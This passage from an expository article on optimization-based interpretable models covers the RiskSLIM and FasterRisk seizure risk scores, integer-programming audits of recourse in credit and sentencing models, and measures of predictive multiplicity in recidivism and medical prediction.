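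epileptiform discharges                          1 point
LPD, LRDA or BIPD (three named EEG patterns)     1 point
fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern       1 point
an earlier seizure                               1 point
brief rhythmic discharges                        2 points

Total     0     1     2     3     4     5     6 or more
Risk    <5%   12%   27%   50%   73%   88%   >95%
```

The score had a calibration error of 2.7% and an AUC of 0.819 in cross-validation. Some of its items could require a doctor to check many patterns, so the neurologists then asked whether a simpler score would do almost as well. Ustun and Rudin returned to the data, which had 87 variables and covered 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals. A seizure followed within 24 hours in 12.5% of cases.

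The new score could use at most four features. Other rules prevented it, for example, from treating earlier seizures as lowering the risk, or from mixing variables about one specific pattern with variables about any pattern. These requirements added 20 constraints to the program, and the solver still proved that its model was optimal within 20 minutes. The model had a calibration error of 2.5% and an AUC of 0.801.

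Six pooled heuristics produced scores that met every requirement, and the best of these had an AUC of 0.745 in the paper's table (0.754 in the text). Logistic regression with fractional coefficients reached about 0.845 with no limit on the number of features, and its final model used 26. Limited to four features, it reached only 0.742. A hospital that had tried only these methods could easily have concluded that no four-feature score reaches an AUC of 0.80.

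The certificate also made it easier for the neurologists to decide whether to add a fifth feature. A five-feature RiskSLIM model had an AUC of 0.816, which was 0.015 higher than that of the four-feature model. They weighed this gain against the extra time needed to check the fifth feature and preferred the four-feature model.

For the final model and its cross-validation, Ustun and Rudin fit 6 RiskSLIM models, compared with 33,000 regressions for each pooled heuristic. The heuristics could not account for most of the requirements during training, so the researchers had to try 1,100 settings and discard the models that violated a requirement. Between 2% and 20% of the settings produced acceptable models, depending on the heuristic. The difference in computing time is smaller than the difference in model counts, because six programs of up to 20 minutes each can take two hours, while a single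 regression is quick to fit. The comparison also does not show how well a heuristic would do if it searched only among models that meet the requirements.

Hospitals have since tested the six-item score on new patients. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that several earlier studies had validated it on continuous EEG. Hsiao and colleagues applied it to 670 routine recordings, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long, from one hospital in Taiwan. The share of recordings followed by a seizure within 24 hours rose from 12% at a score of 1 (26 of 218) to 100% at 4 or more (5 of 5). All 86 of the recordings followed by a seizure in that period had a score of at least 1.

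These results are encouraging, but the study was retrospective, and the item that most often added a point was an earlier seizure, which a doctor can identify without an EEG. The studies test whether the score works, but a score from a good heuristic might have worked just as well.

The score can also help doctors decide how long to monitor a patient. Hsiao and colleagues give the recommended minimum as 1 hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for 1 and 24 hours for 2 or more. Stopping early for low-risk patients can also help other patients. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* notes that where resources are limited, long monitoring of some patients may restrict access for the rest.

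### The case for fast heuristics

One of the strongest challenges to RiskSLIM comes from a group that includes Rudin herself. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, present a heuristic that trains risk scores in under five minutes, without a commercial solver. It works in three steps:

1. **Find a good fractional model.** The algorithm starts with one feature and adds one at a time. At each size it keeps the ten best models it has found and tries to extend each of them. This is called a beam search. It limits the number of features directly, so it avoids the shrinkage that makes penalized regressions poor when they may use only a few features.
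2. **Collect alternatives.** It removes one feature from the best model, puts another in its place and refits the coefficients. It keeps the new model if the loss is at most 30% higher.
3. **Scale and round.** It multiplies each model's coefficients by 20 different numbers, rounds one coefficient at a time, and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

The multiplier in the last step solves the calibration problem of rescaled rounding. Liu and colleagues give an example with coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Plain rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which loses half the features. Multiplying by 3.45 first gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. To get a patient's risk, FasterRisk divides the total by 3.45 before converting it into a probability, so the larger points do not exaggerate the risk. The score comes with a table of risks, so users never see the division.

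Liu and colleagues compared RiskSLIM and FasterRisk on nine datasets, using models with two to ten features. RiskSLIM often reached its 15-minute limit. It timed out on models with more than four features on the income data, and on models with more than one feature on a credit dataset with 1,917 yes-or-no features. FasterRisk had higher training and test AUC on most datasets, and a lower training loss in almost every case. It still did better when RiskSLIM had an hour per model. They then ran RiskSLIM for four days on one training split of each dataset, with ten-feature models. FasterRisk still had the lower loss on all but the mushroom and spam data, where the two were close.

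Part of that advantage comes from FasterRisk's larger set of allowed models. RiskSLIM uses its integer points as coefficients, so it cannot use a coefficient of 1.45. FasterRisk can, by dividing 5 points by 3.45. Its model can therefore have a lower loss than the certified optimum of the RiskSLIM problem, and Liu and colleagues attribute its lead to the larger model class. The comparison shows that FasterRisk is the better tool for getting an accurate score quickly, but not how close either method came to the best model in its own class.

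FasterRisk does have a partial guarantee. Let uⱼ be the fractional part of coefficient j after scaling. Then rounding raises the total loss over n examples by at most

```
√( n × Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢ xᵢⱼ)² uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) )
```

where lᵢ limits how fast the loss of example i can change. A coefficient that is already whole adds nothing to the bound, and one halfway between two whole numbers adds the most. But the bound only compares the rounded model with the fractional model it came from. If the beam search missed the best combination of features, the bound gives no sign of it.

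Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and co-authors have argued for an even simpler method, select-regress-and-round. An analyst selects a few features, fits a regression to them, then rescales and rounds the coefficients. Ustun and Rudin's benchmark partly supports this, because rescaled rounding ranked people about as well as RiskSLIM when both used five features. That may be enough for a judge or doctor who only needs to know which cases to look at first. The method is riskier if the probabilities guide treatment. On the seizure data, rescaled rounding had a calibration error of 12.4%, five times that of RiskSLIM, and its AUC was 0.761 even though it didn't have to satisfy all of the neurologists' rules.

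These rules are the best argument for the exact method. The FasterRisk experiments limit only the number of features and the size of the points. An analyst with 20 further requirements could search the alternative models FasterRisk produces for one that meets them all. This might work better than Ustun and Rudin's pooled heuristics did, because those started from penalized regressions. But if none of the alternatives qualifies, only an exact search that finishes can show whether any allowed model would.

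Speed also matters in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that users rarely train a model only once. They look at the result, change a constraint and try again, which is hard to do if every attempt takes an hour. But an exact solver may be useful before the hour is up. According to Justin and colleagues, current solvers typically find high-quality solutions within seconds and often spend the remaining time proving optimality. Problems with weak relaxations can still require so much enumeration that solvers cannot complete the proof at large scale.

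An analyst can also combine the two methods. For any fixed multiplier, dividing the features and the constant term by that multiplier turns FasterRisk's problem into an ordinary RiskSLIM problem. The solver could start from FasterRisk's model and be used mainly to raise the lower bound, which would show how much better any other score with that multiplier could be.

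## Auditing models for recourse and conflicting predictions

SLIM, RiskSLIM and the checklist program all search for a model, whereas an audit starts with a finished one. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) ask whether a person denied a loan by a lender's model, for example, could get approved by changing inputs they can act on. They call this ability recourse and test for it with an integer program whose variables describe changes to that person's features, while the model's coefficients stay fixed.

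Suppose a scoring system approves a loan at 4 points, giving 2 points for savings, 1 for no recent missed payment and 3 for never having defaulted. An applicant who has never defaulted but has no savings and recently missed a payment scores 3, so either saving or paying on time for a while would be enough. An applicant who once defaulted can reach only 2 + 1 = 3 points, so nothing they do will get them the loan.

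### The recourse program

For a person with features x and a linear model with coefficients w, the program is

```
minimize     cost of the action a
subject to   w·(x + a) ≥ 0          (the model now approves)
             a in the action set A(x)
```

The action set contains the changes that the auditor treats as possible. For example, a person cannot change their age at will, and can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each allowed change and picks at most one change per feature. Because the auditor calculates the cost function for every allowed change in advance, the function can have almost any shape.

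If the integer program is feasible, the solver returns the easiest action that would change the prediction. If it is infeasible, the person has no recourse. Some heuristics consider only changes that would give the person the same features as someone else in the training data, so when they find nothing, a different change might still work.

Addition was enough to settle the past defaulter's case without a solver. It is enough whenever features can change independently, because making the best change to each feature gives the highest reachable score. The integer program is more useful for finding the easiest action and for handling features that depend on each other.

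For audits, Ustun and colleagues define the cost of an action as the largest percentile shift it makes in any feature. If the minimum cost of recourse is 0.25, a person must shift at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more to get the desired prediction.

Lenders could also use the program to advise applicants. US law requires them to explain a denial, but the reasons may be things the applicant cannot change. Ustun and colleagues propose also giving applicants a flipset, a list of changes that would each reverse the decision. To build one, the solver finds the easiest action, excludes that combination of features and searches again. One person in their study could get credit by raising their latest payment from $0 to $790, or by raising it to $515 and having one more month with a zero balance.

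### Three credit audits

Ustun and colleagues audited models for three public credit datasets. The solver needed less than 0.1 seconds per person.

The first dataset covers 30,000 credit card customers. The researchers trained nine logistic regressions with increasingly strong lasso penalties, and assumed that people could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns. Stronger penalties barely changed the test error, but they removed features that people could act on. This raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people without recourse. The model with the lowest cross-validation error left some people without recourse, although models that were almost as accurate provided it to everyone. The researchers repeated the audit with different action sets and traced the lack of recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted.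 A lender could replace it with one for recent defaults.

In the second audit, the researchers trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. Lenders' data often lack young adults, who may have too little credit history to get loans. Both models approved 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.66 under the model trained without them and 0.14 under the other. The third audit found that the cost of recourse could differ between men and women with similar predicted risks, even though the model did not use gender.

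### Objections to the proof

One objection is that the proof depends on the auditor's choice of action set. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend setting loose limits on the changes it allows. The program may then count a raise from $50,000 to $1 million as recourse, but such cases are easy to spot because the change has a high difficulty score.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023), which Ustun co-wrote, recommends using only constraints that nobody could dispute. Real applicants face these constraints and more, so if the program is already infeasible, adding an applicant's personal constraints cannot make it feasible. But an action that the program allows may still be impossible for a particular person, so the audit can show that a model leaves some people without recourse but cannot show that everyone has it.

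Another objection is that the 2019 program ignores causal effects. Changing one feature may change others, and an action that wins approval may not make anyone a better borrower. For example, the paper's flipsets for a 28-year-old include going from zero to one payment that is 60 to 89 days late. Ustun and colleagues suggest keeping only the actions that are also likely to improve repayment. Kothari and colleagues add predictable side effects to the action set, so that two more years of account history also make the applicant two years older. Cheon and colleagues handle uncertain side effects by sampling, and *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses a causal model to estimate an action's probability of success.

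The proof also assumes that the model stays the same. An applicant might spend a year following a flipset and then face a new model. Ustun and colleagues define recourse relative to a fixed model and recommend periodic audits. These would detect a new model that removes recourse, but would not help an applicant who had relied on the old one. Other researchers have developed methods that look for actions likely to still work after a model update.

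### Beyond linear models

For a random forest or a neural network, the recourse program would have to encode the whole model, which can make it too large to solve. Kothari and colleagues avoid this by using an integer program only to list the points a person can reach, called the reachable set. The program finds the smallest change in the action set, records the resulting point, excludes it and searches again. When the program becomes infeasible, the list is provably complete. The auditor then runs the model on every point in the list. If the model denies them all, the person has no recourse.

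The auditor can reuse a reachable set for any number of models. However, the set grows exponentially with the number of features, and the method can prove a lack of recourse only for discrete features. Kothari and colleagues save time by listing the changes separately for groups of features that do not affect each other.

An auditor can sometimes verify that a model offers recourse without running it. Suppose that 30% of the people in a dataset who repaid their loans have features that an applicant could reach. A model that denied the applicant at every reachable point would wrongly reject all of those people, so any model with a false negative rate below 30% on that dataset must offer the applicant recourse.

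Kothari and colleagues used reachable sets to audit three kinds of models. The table shows the share of denied applicants who had no recourse:

| Dataset (people) | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (5,842) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit (1,000) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Financial distress (120,268) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest had the same test AUC, about 0.78, so a lender could have reduced the number of people without recourse by choosing XGBoost, without lowering the AUC.

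The 2019 program did poorly in this comparison, in which Kothari and colleagues ran it with constraints on single features only. On the home equity data, it recommended impossible actions to 41.1% of the people whom logistic regression denied. DiCE, a heuristic, found no action for 42.7% of the people whom XGBoost denied, but about half of them did have recourse.

*CERBO* (2026) presents a method that modifies gradient-boosted trees, the type of model that XGBoost trains, instead of only auditing them. The method makes recourse available at a rate the developer requests and certifies that rate statistically.

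### Groups whose predictions cannot change

ReVer, the 2025 method by Lawless and colleagues, audits whole groups of possible applicants, including people who are not in any dataset. It describes a group as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. A solver can prove that nobody in a given box has recourse by finding multipliers like those that ruled out the clinic director's questionnaire. ReVer treats both the multipliers and the limits of the box as variables, and searches for the largest box with a valid proof. The constraints multiply these variables together, which makes them quadratic and the program harder to solve. Whole-number features could require a separate proof for every combination of values, but Lawless and colleagues prove that a single relaxation gives the right answer for many common constraints.

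They tested ReVer on 155 groups in the home equity data. In 91.6% of the groups, everyone in the training data had recourse, but ReVer could certify recourse for all possible applicants in only 54.2%. In the remaining 37.4%, everyone in the training data had recourse but at least one possible applicant did not, though some of these applicants may have combinations of features that no real person has.

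The researchers also audited Pennsylvania's sentencing risk score. They needed no data on defendants because the score is public. They allowed every feature to change except age and gender, even criminal history. ReVer still found two groups that could never score below 5 points, the limit for low risk.

ReVer took less than five seconds on average, but it works only for linear models. For tree ensembles, Lawless and colleagues expect the program to be too large to solve.

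### Would an equally good model decide differently?

The home equity audit showed that two models with the same AUC can leave different numbers of people without recourse. Equally good models can also disagree about whom to approve in the first place, which is called predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it over a level set, which contains all models of a given class whose training error is at most ε above that of a baseline model. They define two measures:

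- **Ambiguity** is the share of people who get a different prediction from at least one model in the level set.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single model from the level set replaced the baseline.

In their example, 100 people are spread evenly over the four combinations of two yes-or-no features. People with exactly one of the features are positive, and the rest are negative. No linear model classifies all four combinations correctly, but four different models each classify three correctly. Any two of these models disagree on 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. Some of the models classify each person as positive and others as negative, so the ambiguity is 100%.

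To compute discrepancy, Marx and colleagues search for the model h in the level set that agrees with the baseline as rarely as possible:

```
minimize     number of people for whom h agrees with the baseline
subject to   error of h ≤ error of the baseline + ε
```

For ambiguity, they solve a separate program for each person i:

```
minimize     number of training errors of h
subject to   h gives person i the opposite of the baseline's prediction
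```

If the lowest possible error is within ε of the baseline's, person i's prediction is ambiguous. Both programs count errors or agreements using the same kind of constraint as SLIM, but allow fractional coefficients.

If the solver finds a model in the level set that reverses person i's prediction, the prediction is ambiguous, even if the solver then runs out of time. Anyone can check that model. A proven lower bound is necessary only to show that no such model exists.

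The ambiguity program, which counts predictions that can change, resembles an earlier step in SLIM. In 2015, Ustun and Rudin described how to shrink the training data before solving the main program by removing examples whose predictions cannot change. They solve the relaxation, then solve it again for each example with that example's prediction forced to flip. If the objective rises above a certain limit, every optimal model must make the original prediction, so they can discard the example without changing the solution. On a bankruptcy dataset, this removed over 40% of the examples when they set the limit with a trivial model, and over 80% with a better one.

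### How much disagreement is possible

Marx and colleagues prove a simple limit:

```
discrepancy ≤ 2 × (baseline error) + ε
```

When two yes-or-no models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed their combined errors. If the baseline has an error of 20% and the tolerance is 1%, the other model's error is at most 21%, so they can disagree on at most 41% of people. The example with 100 people reaches this limit, because each model has an error of 25% and the discrepancy is 50%.

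The limit also helps explain why the baseline should be an exact solution. If the best possible error is 20% but a heuristic returns a baseline with an error of 25%, the level set includes models with errors of up to 26%, and the limit rises to 51%. Some of the disagreement may then come from the baseline's avoidable mistakes. With a certified baseline, any remaining conflict comes from the data, the model class and the tolerance.

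### Recidivism predictions

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity on eight recidivism datasets with a tolerance of 1% and found ambiguity between 4% and 53%. On rearrest data from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, the baseline had a training error of 32.7% and ambiguity was 44%. Discrepancy was 17%, far below the limit of 66.4%. On a related dataset about violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

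They also tried a method without integer programming, training 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties and comparing the good ones. With this method, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the rearrest data.

The exact method takes much longer. Marx and colleagues allowed up to six hours each for the baseline, the discrepancy programs and the ambiguity programs. On the rearrest data, six hours is about five seconds per person in the training set, although people with identical features can share a program.

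It is less clear what a court should do with the results. Marx and colleagues recommend reporting multiplicity alongside test error, and suggest that developers could give people with conflicting predictions the favorable one or not use the model. Choosing the fairest of the good models may still leave many candidates. When they tried this on the rearrest data, 102 models were within 1% of the best on their fairness measure.

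More recent work tries to use or reduce the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives up some accuracy to make the models agree more often. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model chosen at random from the level set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory one, which is a reason to search the set deliberately. It also points out that predictions can change with the training data, and a level set built on one dataset does not cover this source of arbitrariness.

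### Probabilities and neural networks

Two models can give everyone the same yes-or-no prediction but different risk estimates. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) give an example in which one person's predicted risk is 9.3% under one model and 40.0% under another that performs almost equally well. They count a conflict when a model's risk estimate differs from the baseline model's by at least a chosen amount.

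Ambiguity is easier to measure in this setting because it requires no whole-number variables. For each person, the researchers fit the best logistic regression that keeps that person's predicted risk above or below a chosen value. Measuring discrepancy still requires a yes-or-no variable to mark each conflict, and the solver approximates the logistic loss with planes, as in RiskSLIM.

On a sleep apnea dataset, with a loss tolerance of 1% and a conflict threshold of 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 95.8% but discrepancy was only 1.2%. Almost every patient's predicted risk could change substantially under some competing model, but no single model changed many patients' predictions at once. A hospital that looked only at discrepancy would conclude that the choice of model hardly matters, even though it could greatly change an individual patient's predicted risk.

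Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, object that yes-or-no measures can also exaggerate disagreement, because predicted risks of 49% and 51% are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold. They instead measure how far apart the predicted probabilities for one person can be. Their measure is 2^C, where C is the largest possible average divergence, in bits, of the models' predictions from a common center. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals 1 if all models agree and 2 if one model is certain of yes and another is certain of no. Risks of 49% and 51% give about 1.0002, and risks of 10% and 90% give about 1.45.

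Neural networks make an exact audit of multiplicity much harder. Recourse audits can treat a network as a black box, because the auditor searches over one person's features and only has to run the network on each reachable point. A multiplicity audit has to search over networks, which may have millions of weights. Hsu and Calmon consider an exhaustive search infeasible, so they adjust the weights of a trained network to push one person's prediction as far as possible while keeping the loss low. Their method found more disagreement than training 100 networks from different random starting points. But both methods examine only part of the level set, so they give lower bounds on multiplicity.

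A lower bound can still be close to the true value. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small sets of models closely approximated the ambiguity of about two million enumerated decision trees. The models in a small set have to differ in the right ways, for example in both their training data and their settings. The 1,100 logistic regressions may have done so badly because they differed only in their penalties. The researchers could check their approximation against the enumerated trees, but nobody has such a list for a large neural network, so an auditor who samples networks and finds no conflict cannot rule one out.
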